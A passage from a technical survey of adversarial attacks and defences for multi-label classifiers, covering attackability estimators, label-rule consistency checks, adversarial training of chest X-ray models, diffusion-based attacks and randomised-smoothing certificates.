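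For two present labels with weight vectors of length 5, the term is the length of the vectors' sum, which is about 7.1 if they are perpendicular and 10 if they are identical. With a budget of 0.3, an attack can therefore add at most 2.1 to the loss in the perpendicular case and 3.0 in the identical case. When both margins are 1.2, as in the earlier example, the clean hinge loss is zero and the actual worst-case losses are 1.7 and 2.6. The difference grows with the number of labels. For 16 present labels with weight vectors of the same length, the term is 20 if the vectors are all perpendicular to each other and 80 if they are identical.

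The term also depends on the true labels. If only one of two labels with identical weights applies, the signed vectors cancel and the term is 5. Identical weights are worse on average whenever the labels agree (both present or both absent) on more than about 41% of inputs. Most pairs agree well above that rate, because most labels are absent from most inputs. For example, two unrelated labels that each apply to 7% of pictures agree on 87% of them.

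Yang and colleagues put the transfer term into a new bound on adversarial risk:

$$R_\varepsilon(h) \le \hat{R}_\varepsilon(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sup_{W} \big(L(W,z) + \varepsilon\, T(W,z)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

Both risks are averages over possible training sets, and the supremum covers all weights that training could produce. The quantity $I$ is the conditional mutual information between the classifier and its training data. Its definition uses $n$ pairs of examples, with a coin toss for each pair deciding which example goes into the training set. $I$ measures how much the trained classifier reveals about the coin tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. A classifier that has memorised its training examples can reveal every toss. The added term is then about 1.2 times the typical worst-case loss, which makes the bound useless. If the classifier reveals only 1% of that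 information, the factor drops to 0.12.

This bound supports adversarial training more directly than the earlier theorem does. The attacker has a separate budget for each example, so the first term is exactly the loss that adversarial training minimises. The budget also appears in the added term, so attacks can widen the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

The argument about clean accuracy is weaker. Yang and colleagues reason that aligned weight vectors contain less information, which should lower $I$ and therefore the risk on clean data. They support this by bounding $I$ by the entropy of the weights plus the entropy of the data. But $I$ can never exceed $n$ bits, and the entropy of the data alone is normally larger than that, so the bound can't show that alignment makes a difference. The evidence that learning correlations helps comes more from experience with multi-label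 classifiers than from this theorem.

### The soft attackability estimator

The transfer term ignores how close each label is to its threshold. Yang and colleagues' soft attackability estimator (SAE) takes this into account and also works for neural networks. Moving an input in some direction changes each score at a rate given by its gradient, which gives a rough distance at which each label flips. The estimator adds up the reciprocals of these distances, leaving out labels that move away from their thresholds, and takes the direction with the highest total:

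$$\phi(x) = \max_{S} \Big\| \sum_{j \in S} \frac{\nabla h_j(x)}{h_j(x)} \Big\|_2.$$

In the two-label example, each vector in the sum has length $5/1.2 \approx 4.2$, the reciprocal of 0.24. The score is 5.9 for perpendicular weights and 8.3 for identical ones. A greedy search builds the set $S$ by adding, at each step, the label that lengthens the sum most. Unlike GASE, the search doesn't require an attack or a budget.

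If the score leaves out the budget, one label very near its threshold can dominate it. A label with a gradient of length 5 and a margin of 0.01 contributes 500. Sixteen labels with identical weights, the same gradient length and margins of 1.2 contribute only 67 together, although a perturbation of 0.24 brings all of them to their thresholds.

Yang and colleagues compared the estimator with GASE on three datasets, using five classifiers for each that differed only in the strength of their nuclear-norm penalty. The two measures ranked the classifiers in the same order every time, but the sizes of the differences matched less well. On VOC2012, one increase in the penalty cut the estimator's score from 127 to 78 but reduced the number of wrong labels only from 10.1 to 9.3. Because only the penalty varied, the test doesn't show that the estimator can rank classifiers trained by different methods.

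### A penalty instead of perturbed samples

ARM-SAE, their training method, adds a version of this score to the clean loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ L(h(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \max_{S} \Big\| \sum_{j \in S} \frac{y_{ij} \nabla h_j(x_i)}{\max(e^{y_{ij} h_j(x_i)}, \alpha)} \Big\|_2 \right].$$

The denominator uses an exponential instead of the score because dividing by the score would give an infinite penalty at the threshold and a smaller penalty for more confident mistakes. With the exponential, a label with a margin of 1.2 has a weight of 0.3, a label on the threshold has a weight of 1, and a wrong label with a margin of $-1$ has a weight of 2.7. The constant $\alpha$, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.01, caps the weight at 100.

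Adversarial training moves each input to a damaging point within the perturbation budget and lowers the loss there. ARM-SAE instead reduces the slope of the scores at the clean input, especially in directions that several labels share. For a linear classifier the two methods are similar, because the slope is the same everywhere and adversarial training with the hinge loss already penalises the length of the summed weight vectors. In a neural network, the slope at the clean input may be of little use for predicting the scores at a point further away.

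Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested a similar penalty on single-label ImageNet classifiers. Their Swin transformer, which uses smooth activation functions, reached 51.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training with three PGD steps. Training with the penalty took about 63% of the computing time of adversarial training. At 1/255 the difference in robust accuracy was only 0.4 points, although the adversarially trained network had been trained for the 4/255 budget.

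On a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, the penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. Inception-V3 also has ReLU units, so ARM-SAE may not suit it. Skipping the attack doesn't necessarily save time either, because the penalty, like GASE, needs a separate backward pass for each label.

### Comparison with other penalties

Yang and colleagues compared ARM-SAE with two simpler versions. ARM-Single penalises each label's gradient separately, so it makes scores less steep but does not address transfer. ARM-Primal penalises the transfer term of the last layer's weights and ignores the margins. Each cell gives micro-F1 followed by macro-F1 under attack.

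| Dataset and budget | No penalty | ARM-Single | ARM-Primal | ARM-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkerware, 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| Stalkerware, 0.2 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.25 |
| VOC2012, 0.1 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.38 |
| VOC2012, 1 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.23 |
| Planet, 0.1 | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.53 / 0.24 |
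| Planet, 1 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.08 |

ARM-SAE has the highest micro-F1 in every row, three to eight points above the nuclear-norm penalty. ARM-Single achieves roughly half the gain in micro-F1, so much of the improvement seems to come from making each label's score less steep. The rest of the gain is consistent with transfer having an effect.

The comparison has no adversarial-training baseline and doesn't report each method's performance on clean data, so it can't show whether ARM-SAE does better or worse than training on worst-case samples, or how much clean performance it lost.

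### The trade-off on the stalkerware data

The ARM-SAE experiments on the stalkerware data include clean scores. The penalty was increased step by step, and each classifier was attacked with a budget of 0.05. Alignment is the average absolute cosine between the labels' weight vectors.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Alignment | Clean micro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 | Micro-F1 under attack | Macro-F1 under attack |
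|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The average alignment understates the change because it includes each label's comparison with itself, and these comparisons contribute 0.06 to the average. Between different labels, alignment falls from about 0.18 to 0.06.

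The strongest penalty raises micro-F1 under attack by 0.19 and lowers clean micro-F1 by only 0.06. But clean macro-F1 falls by 0.20, from about 0.66 to 0.46, so the rare labels must have lost the most. A penalty on sharing would plausibly hurt these labels most, because they have few examples of their own and gain the most from evidence they share with other labels.

This could be a serious problem for a stalkerware detector. If an app's most harmful function is also an uncommon one, the classifier might miss it even without an attack. The rare labels also gain less robustness, since macro-F1 under attack rises by only 0.09.

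The exact figures are uncertain because the test set is small. It has about 193 apps and 400 true labels, which averages 25 apps per label, but a rare label may have only a few. Missing a few apps can therefore noticeably change macro-F1, though chance is unlikely to explain such a steady decline. It's also unclear how much of the trade-off comes from lower alignment, because the penalty shrinks the weights as well as separating them.

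### Rules between labels as a defence

Relations between labels can also reveal an attack. In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (2020), Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues write known relations as logical rules, such as "every cat is an animal" and "no vehicle is an animal". They then score how badly a prediction breaks each rule. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "animal" only 0.2, the violation score for the cat rule is $0.9 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.72$.

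Melacci and colleagues add the violations to the training loss, which lets the classifier learn from images without labels. At test time, the classifier rejects any input whose total violation exceeds a threshold, which is set so that at most about 10% of clean validation images are rejected. Neither the training nor the rejection requires perturbed samples.

The tests used a set of animal pictures with 33 labels for species and features, and CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes and 20 broader groups. The black-box attacker built perturbations using a similar network and didn't know the rules. The white-box attacker knew everything and searched for perturbations that obeyed the rules. The table gives accuracy on the species or the 100 classes, for the networks whose training also updated the last convolutional layer.

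| Dataset and defence | Clean | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, none | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% |
| Animals, rules in training | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% |
| Animals, rules in training and rejection | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 59.4% | 48.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-100, rules in training | 60.0% | 51.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100, rules in training and rejection | 56.7% | 60.2% | 37.6% |

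Using the rules in training improved both clean and robust accuracy. Only 30% of the training images had labels, so the rules supplied information that the data lacked. A fully labelled dataset would already contain this information.

The rejection figures overstate robustness because a rejected image counts as correct if it was attacked and as wrong if it was clean. Accuracy under attack can therefore reach 98.3% when clean accuracy is 93.2%, and a classifier that rejected every image would score 100% under attack.

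Rejection helped less on CIFAR-100, where the rules only linked classes to their groups. The classifier often gave an attacked image a wrong class together with that class's group, which broke no rule. Melacci and colleagues call labels strongly paired when the classifier obeys the rules about as well in the space around the data as on the data itself, which leaves rejection with nothing to detect.

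### Attacks that obey the rules

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, showed how completely an informed attacker can evade such a check. They tested whether predictions for VOC images fitted their WordNet label tree. The attacks tried to remove one label with a budget of about one brightness step. The ranges below cover three classifiers.

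- When the attack ignored the other labels, the check caught 37% to 72% of the successful attacks.
- When the attack held all other labels fixed, the check caught 92% to 95%, because removing "car" while keeping "vehicle" leaves a vehicle of no particular kind.
- When the attack also removed the related labels and held the rest fixed, the check caught none, and the attack still succeeded on 93% to 100% of the pictures.

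Melacci and colleagues expect that attackers often won't know the rules. That is plausible for specialised knowledge, but anyone can download WordNet.

It is less clear whether learned correlations help an attacker get past the check by accident. One of the three classifiers, ML-GCN, explicitly learns how labels relate. When attacks ignored other labels, the check caught them most often on ML-GCN. In their 2024 paper, Mahmood and Elhamifar used a larger budget and a different optimiser and got the opposite order. Such attacks left consistent predictions on 75.5% of pictures for ML-GCN and 52.8% for a classifier trained with the asymmetric loss. They suggest that learned correlations help these attacks because removing one label tends to remove related ones too.

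In *CARE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) show with a single-label task that rules can also correct a prediction instead of only rejecting it. Their system combines an animal classifier with detectors for attributes such as "furry" and uses weighted rules to choose an answer. Against perturbations of Euclidean size up to 2, it certified the correct answer for 61.8% of animal pictures, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier method. The certificate covers the whole system, so it holds even if the attacker knows the rules. On road signs, with perturbations up to 0.4, the gain was only about one percentage point.

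### Whether the findings conflict

Yang and colleagues find that relations between labels make a classifier easier to attack, while Melacci and colleagues use such relations to defend one. The two findings are compatible because the harmful relations are in the weights, where several labels depend on the same features, while the useful ones are rules about which combinations of labels make sense. These rules can detect an attack only if the labels don't all change together.

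In the two-label example, suppose the labels are "car" and "vehicle", both margins are 1.2, and a rule states that every car is a vehicle. An attacker wants to remove "vehicle". If the weights are identical, a perturbation of 0.24 brings both labels to their thresholds, and a slightly longer one removes both without breaking the rule. If the weights are perpendicular, the slightly longer perturbation removes only "vehicle", and the classifier rejects the result because it contradicts the rule. An attacker who knows the rule must also remove "car", which requires a perturbation of at least 0.34, more than a budget of 0.3 allows. However, the rule protects only "vehicle", because removing "car" alone leaves a consistent answer and still takes just 0.24.

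Training with rules pushes related predictions to agree, which could align the labels' gradients, whereas ARM-SAE pushes the gradients apart. Yet in Melacci and colleagues' experiments, training with rules usually made classifiers harder to attack, or at least no easier. This result doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' findings, because Melacci and colleagues measured accuracy on the main classes, not how many labels an attack changed at once, and their classifiers also learned from unlabelled images.

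One could settle this by training a classifier with ARM-SAE, adding a rule check and attacking the result with full knowledge of both, but none of these papers reports such an experiment. Melacci and colleagues do propose combining their rules with adversarial training, so that perturbed inputs break the rules more clearly.

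## Adversarial training of chest X-ray classifiers

Most published experiments on adversarially training multi-label classifiers seem to use chest X-rays, which often show several findings at once. The public CheXpert dataset has 224,316 images and 14 labels. ChestX-ray14, which some papers call ChestX-ray8, has 112,120 images and 14 labels. Studies using either dataset mostly report AUC.

### How far an attack lowers AUC

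In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021; not the Xu group that studied support vector machines) attacked CheXNet, a 121-layer chest X-ray classifier with no defence. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) still uses CheXNet as its example of a chest X-ray classifier.

| Attack on ChestX-ray14 | Accuracy | AUC |
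|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 0.807 |
| PGD, budget 2/255, 1 step | 64.1% | 0.562 |
| PGD, budget 4/255, 4 steps | 45.5% | 0.308 |
| Perturbations from a second network | 39.5% | 0.748 |

Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The stronger PGD attack reduced CheXNet's AUC well below that because it uses the true labels, lowering the score for a disease in patients who have it and raising the score in patients who don't. The second network lowered accuracy even more but reduced the AUC only slightly, possibly because it moved most scores in the same direction and so kept their order.

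An attacker can also choose the false diagnosis. CheXNet correctly detected three conditions in one X-ray, with probabilities of 95%, 97% and 73%. After a PGD attack aimed at two other labels, all three probabilities were below 3%, and the network predicted a hernia (92%) and a mass (98%).

In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), PGD with a budget of 1/255, a single brightness step, cut the AUC of an undefended ResNet-18 from 0.71 to 0.23.

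The attacker doesn't need access to the target network either. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rao, Cao et al., 2020) computed perturbations for one CheXpert classifier and applied them to another, whose AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.28. But the perturbation budget of 0.3 was very large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, it allowed changes of about 77 brightness steps, which anyone would notice.

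### Adversarial training on 191,000 X-rays

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained a ResNet-50 on 191,027 frontal X-rays from CheXpert. Their ten-step PGD attack could change each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one and a quarter brightness levels and less than a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. In their plots, small perturbations sharply lowered the ordinary network's performance, while the adversarially trained network lost little.

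Plain adversarial training lowered the clean AUC. The loss was significant on two small datasets (3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 lung CT patches) and much smaller on the X-rays. The datasets also differ in body part, type of scan and labels, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

To test the effect of dataset size more cleanly, Han and colleagues trained on random samples of 1% and 10% of the X-rays. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax (air around a lung), plain adversarial training did about as well with 10% of the images as with all of them. More data alone therefore didn't remove the drop in performance for these findings, which is some evidence against the idea that too little data is the only cause.

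Adversarial training did worst on pneumonia, where its results were less accurate and less stable than those of ordinary training. Han and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of examples, since only 2.4% of CheXpert images are positive for pneumonia. Label quality may also matter, because the team counted uncertain mentions of pneumonia as positive. The supplement to their 2020 preprint lists 20,656 pneumonia cases, or 9% of the images, so most of these cases were apparently uncertain.

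### Dual batch normalisation

Han and colleagues recovered the lost AUC by normalising clean and perturbed images separately. If $a$ is a value in one channel (the output of one filter), batch normalisation replaces it with

$$\gamma \, \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the current batch. At test time, the network uses running averages instead. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its other weights.

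Dual batch normalisation gives every channel two sets of these four numbers, one for clean images and one for perturbed images. All other weights are shared. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of 64 images and make a perturbed copy of each with PGD.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the clean set and compute their loss.
3. Run the perturbed copies through the same network with the adversarial set and compute their loss.
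4. Add the two losses and update the weights. The shared weights learn from both losses, but each normalisation set learns only from its own images.

Han and colleagues explain the benefit with an approximation. For a small budget, the worst-case loss is roughly

$$L(x,y) + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ describes how the loss curves around the image. Adversarial training shrinks the last two terms, which makes the loss flatter around each image. They argue that plain adversarial training flattens it too much, so the network loses details that help tell diseases apart. With two sets, this pressure acts on the shared weights and the adversarial set but not on the clean set.

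Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found that separating $\gamma$ and $\beta$ matters more than separating $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The paper also found that the difference in statistics between clean and perturbed images, which is often given as the reason for dual normalisation, is not very large. These findings fit an experiment in the preprint by Han and colleagues, where stronger training attacks on a small network with one hidden layer led to smaller values of $\gamma$ in the adversarial set and left the clean set unchanged. With everything else equal, halving a channel's $\gamma$ halves the effect of a perturbation on that channel's output.

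Plain and dual adversarial training may also differ in a second way. According to the formulas, plain training used only perturbed images, while dual training used both clean and perturbed images. However, according to a figure caption, the network with a single set was also trained on both. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues recovered some clean accuracy just by mixing clean images into the batches, so part of the gain here could also come from the clean images.

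### How strong the evidence on clean AUC is

Han and colleagues found no significant difference in clean AUC between ordinary training and adversarial training with dual normalisation. The preprint lists the AUC for each finding:

| Finding | Ordinary training | Dual normalisation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.18 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.46 |
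| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.40 |
| Pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 | 0.35 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.43 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.33 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.38 |

The averages are close, at 0.871 and 0.864, but the test set has only 202 images and the threshold for significance was a strict 0.001. Even a drop of 0.07 for pneumothorax was far from significant. The network's sensitivity for pneumothorax fell from 0.714 to 0.569, roughly the change from five correct answers out of seven to four, so the difference may be due to a single X-ray.

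The two 95% confidence intervals listed for pneumonia, 0.837 to 0.876 and 0.768 to 0.820, don't overlap, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.35. The intervals are probably too narrow for such a small test set, so they don't help much.

The external test is more convincing because its 22,433 images, from ChestX-ray8, come from a different institution. Dual normalisation again beat plain adversarial training and came close to ordinary training, although it did slightly worse for cardiomegaly, edema and atelectasis. Han and colleagues attribute these weaker results to differences in pixel intensity between the collections and to robust learning's need for more data.

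### Accuracy and robustness in different branches

A hospital that deploys the network has to choose one normalisation set, because it doesn't know whether an incoming image is perturbed. Han and colleagues' result would solve this problem only if the same set gave a high AUC on both clean and perturbed images.

The paper attributes the dual network's preserved accuracy to the clean set and its robustness to the adversarial set, but it doesn't show this. The main text reports no AUC under attack for the dual network, and the plots of performance under attack appear to come from plain adversarial training.

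Other evidence in the paper suggests that the clean set isn't robust. Han and colleagues measured how similar the layers of each network are to one another. After plain adversarial training, roughly the first 35 layers carried almost the same information. The dual network showed this pattern only with the adversarial set, and looked like an ordinary network with the clean set. The loss surface also changed greatly when they switched sets without changing the shared weights. Zhang similarly reports that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ determine how robust a network is at test time.

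Choosing a set for each image wouldn't easily solve the problem, because it would require a detector for perturbed images, which an attacker could also try to fool. Dong and colleagues therefore claim more than the published results show when they write that dual normalisation improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* tested dual normalisation on microscope images of kidney cancer. On clean images, the AUC was 0.960 after ordinary training, 0.954 after plain adversarial training and 0.946 with dual normalisation. Dual normalisation protected well against PGD, but no better than plain adversarial training, which kept an AUC of 0.932 under the strongest attack.

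Adversarial training also improved the X-ray networks' saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the loss. This benefit doesn't depend on there being an attacker. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). The average for X-rays was 0.57 after ordinary training, 2.20 after plain adversarial training and 2.69 with dual normalisation. In a separate rating by one radiologist, adding random noise to the training images gave at most 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. Even the best average is only between "doubtful" and "definite partial" agreement, and Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps improve diagnosis.

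### When the attack exceeds the training budget

Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on 8,000 images from ChestX-ray14 and attacked it with perturbation budgets below, equal to and above the one used in training. They used the same network for clean and perturbed images, so each column shows its performance on both.

| Test budget | Ordinary training | Training budget 4/255 | Training budget 8/255 |
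|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.714 |
| 1/255 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| 2/255 | 0.157 | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| 4/255 | 0.140 | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| 8/255 | 0.117 | 0.304 | 0.355 |

The network trained at 4/255 had an AUC of only 0.304 against an attack at 8/255. However, its AUC did not drop abruptly once the attack exceeded the training budget. It fell by 0.21 between 4/255 and 8/255, while the AUC of the network trained at 8/255 fell by almost as much (0.18) over the same range.

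Neither network did well even against the attack it was trained against. The first was barely better than chance at 4/255, and at 8/255 the second did worse than a classifier that gives every image the same score, which has an AUC of 0.5 under any attack.

Adversarial training raised the clean AUC slightly, and the smaller budget raised it more. Dong and colleagues think small perturbations act as extra training data because X-rays all look similar. That would match what Tsipras and colleagues saw with few training images, but not the losses Han and colleagues found on small datasets. The ordinary network may simply have been weak, since its AUC of 0.71 is well below CheXNet's 0.81. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) still describes a loss of clean performance as the usual result.

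Rao and colleagues got much better results on CheXpert, using six labels. They first trained a DenseNet-121 on clean images, then on a mixture of clean and PGD images with a budget of 4/255, weighting the clean loss 0.6 and the adversarial loss 0.4. AUC was 0.876 on clean images, compared with 0.878 for ordinary training, and 0.807 under PGD, apparently with the same budget as in training. The larger dataset and the initial training on clean images may explain part of the difference from the survey, which also used 20 PGD steps instead of ten.

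Rao and colleagues also tested the network against four gradient attacks that were not used in training, including one with momentum and one that randomly resizes the image at each step. Its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. Training on PGD was enough to make the network resist other attacks, at least those that search the same set of perturbations with similar methods.

Larger budgets again caused a sharp drop in AUC. To counter this, Rao and colleagues combined adversarial training with pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise from the image. The combination's AUC stayed steady as the budget grew, and it was higher than that of adversarial training alone above a budget of about 0.03, nearly twice the training budget. But the perturbations used against adversarial training alone were generated from the defended network itself, while those used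 against the combination were generated from an undefended network. An attack that targets the combination directly might lower its AUC much more.

Xu and colleagues instead varied the attack during training. Their method, MPAdvT, leaves about half of the batches clean and attacks the rest with a random budget between 0.01 and 0.04 and a random number of steps. Under a PGD attack at 4/255, CheXNet's accuracy was 83.9% with this method and 81.6% with ordinary adversarial training. In the survey's tests, which measured AUC, MPAdvT did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training at every budget.

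Accuracy is the less reliable of the two measures because most labels are negative. Han and colleagues count seven ChestX-ray14 diseases in their preprint. If accuracy means the share of correct label decisions, a classifier that never predicted any of these diseases would score about 95%, higher than CheXNet on clean images.

Robustness can also carry over to other collections of X-rays. Dong and colleagues used the MIMIC collection to adversarially train a model that links X-rays to text, then tested it on three other collections without further training. The best of three methods had a clean AUC of 0.866 and a robust AUC of 0.694 on CheXpert. On PadChest, which covers 192 diseases, many of them rare, the figures were 0.627 and 0.505, so performance under attack was barely better than chance.

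### Auxiliary tasks

Extra images are expensive in medicine because experts have to label them. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds extra tasks instead. Its method, Guided Adversarial Training, trains one network on the main task and one or more auxiliary tasks together. Some auxiliary tasks are self-supervised, which means that their labels come from the images themselves. For example, a network could learn to predict how far an image is rotated.

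*GAT* extends the adversarial training objective with a penalty on the curvature of the loss and a rule for weighting the tasks. This curvature is the $H$ in the approximation of Han and colleagues. When it is small, the slope of the loss changes little between a clean image and its perturbed version. With fixed task weights, an easy auxiliary task could dominate training and impair learning of the diagnosis, so Ghamizi and colleagues look for Pareto-optimal solutions, in which no task can improve without making another worse.

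With limited training data, the method raised the robust AUC on CheXpert from 50% to 83%, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 11% to 42%. An AUC of 50% is chance level, so the baseline network on CheXpert was no better than guessing under attack. This baseline is weak but realistic, since plain adversarial training on 8,000 X-rays ended up at nearly the same level in the survey. The choice of auxiliary task also matters, because adding tasks indiscriminately can make a network look more robust than it is.

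### Attacks made with a diffusion model

All the defences so far assume that the attacker adds a small change to each pixel value. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) instead alters the image with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The attack compresses an X-ray, adds noise to the compressed version and uses Stable Diffusion to remove the noise, guided by a short text prompt. It adjusts the prompt's encoding until the classifier misses every disease in the image, without changing the generator or the classifier.

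The reconstructed X-rays resemble the originals more closely than the study's FGSM and PGD images do, but there is no fixed limit on how much any single pixel can change. On a task with 15 labels, the attack lowered the AUC of an EfficientNet classifier from 0.80 to 0.44. Some of that drop could come from the reconstruction itself, since the comparison doesn't include X-rays reconstructed with an ordinary prompt.

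Pal and colleagues then added adversarial images to the training data and retrained the classifier. The table gives its AUC under four attacks, including Carlini-Wagner.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| 50% adversarial images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| 75% adversarial images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

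They describe the added images as coming from the diffusion attack. If so, training on one kind of perturbation helped against the others. The gain against PGD was 0.10, compared with 0.09 against the diffusion attack itself. But they could have used a matching set of training images for each column, in which case the table doesn't measure transfer between attacks.

They also don't say whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained classifier. Images that fooled the old classifier may fool the new one less often simply because its weights have changed, so the true gains could be smaller. Even the best figure, 0.599, is far below the clean AUC of 0.80. One reason may be that they made the adversarial images in advance, whereas PGD training makes new ones against the current network at every step.

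Training on generated images also risks using wrong labels, because a generator can redraw the signs of a disease while the image keeps its original label. Some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images had the same problem, though it's unlikely when pixel changes are limited to a small budget. A clinician who compared the diffusion images with the originals changed the diagnosis for 4.1% of them in a task with one disease and 26.2% in the task with many. With only one clinician, it's hard to tell how many of the changed diagnoses reflect altered images and how many reflect ordinary disagreement over difficult X-rays.

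*CoRPA* (2025) goes further by changing clinical concepts in a patient's radiology report and generating an X-ray to match. Pal and colleagues also describe a defence called SADA, which combines FGSM training with images from Stable Diffusion and reportedly improves robustness. There is still no direct test that trains one multi-label X-ray classifier with PGD and another on diffusion images, then runs fresh attacks of both kinds against each.

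## Checking robustness with certificates: MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX

Most of the robustness figures so far come from attacks, which give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since a stronger attack might find a higher loss. A certificate gives an upper bound on the damage by proving that no perturbation within the budget can exceed it.

In the two-label example, a short calculation proved that no allowed perturbation flips both labels. Such a calculation is usually infeasible for a large neural network, and a search like GASE gives only a lower limit on the number of labels an attacker can make wrong. The statistical bounds on adversarial risk are upper limits, but they apply to the average over all inputs, so they don't certify robustness for a particular photograph or app.

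### Defences that failed against better attacks

Uesato and colleagues define obscurity as the gap between a classifier's true adversarial risk and the risk that a given attack measures. The gap was large for PixelDefend, the denoising method and two other defences. One was a detector that flagged images to which a generative model gave a low probability. It caught 99.7% of PGD images with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but none once the attack also raised that probability. The other defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 36% against an attack on a fixed set of resizings, but about 1% against an attack that sampled new ones at each step.

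Adversarial training held up much better. Uesato and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from small steps in random directions and so doesn't need a gradient. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. This is good evidence that PGD's gradients weren't misleading, though both attacks could have missed the same perturbations.

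A sound test of an adversarially trained multi-label classifier would attack the complete system, including any step that cleans or rejects inputs. It would use PGD to search for the highest loss, GASE to search for the most wrong labels, and a gradient-free attack like SPSA to check whether the gradients are reliable. For each input, the tester should keep the worst result from any attack. The report should give the budget, the attack settings and the classifier's clean F1 score. It should also give the clean score of an ordinarily trained classifier, which Bunzel wants robustness evaluations to include as standard.

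### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them and outputs the most frequent answer.

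A perturbation moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the frequencies can't change a lot. Suppose the classifier predicts a label on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. After any perturbation of Euclidean length at most $R$, it still predicts the label on a share of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\big),$$

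where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $R = \sigma$, a share of 90% can't fall below 61%. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary and a perturbation that pushes straight towards it. For such a classifier the formula is exact, so nobody can improve it without knowing more about the network.

The true share $p$ has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

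### How MultiGuard certifies labels together

*MultiGuard* extends this method to several labels. The underlying classifier votes for a fixed number of labels, $k'$, on each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier predicts the $k$ labels with the most votes. The certificate is a number $e$ such that at least $e$ of the true labels stay among the $k$ predictions under any attack within the budget.

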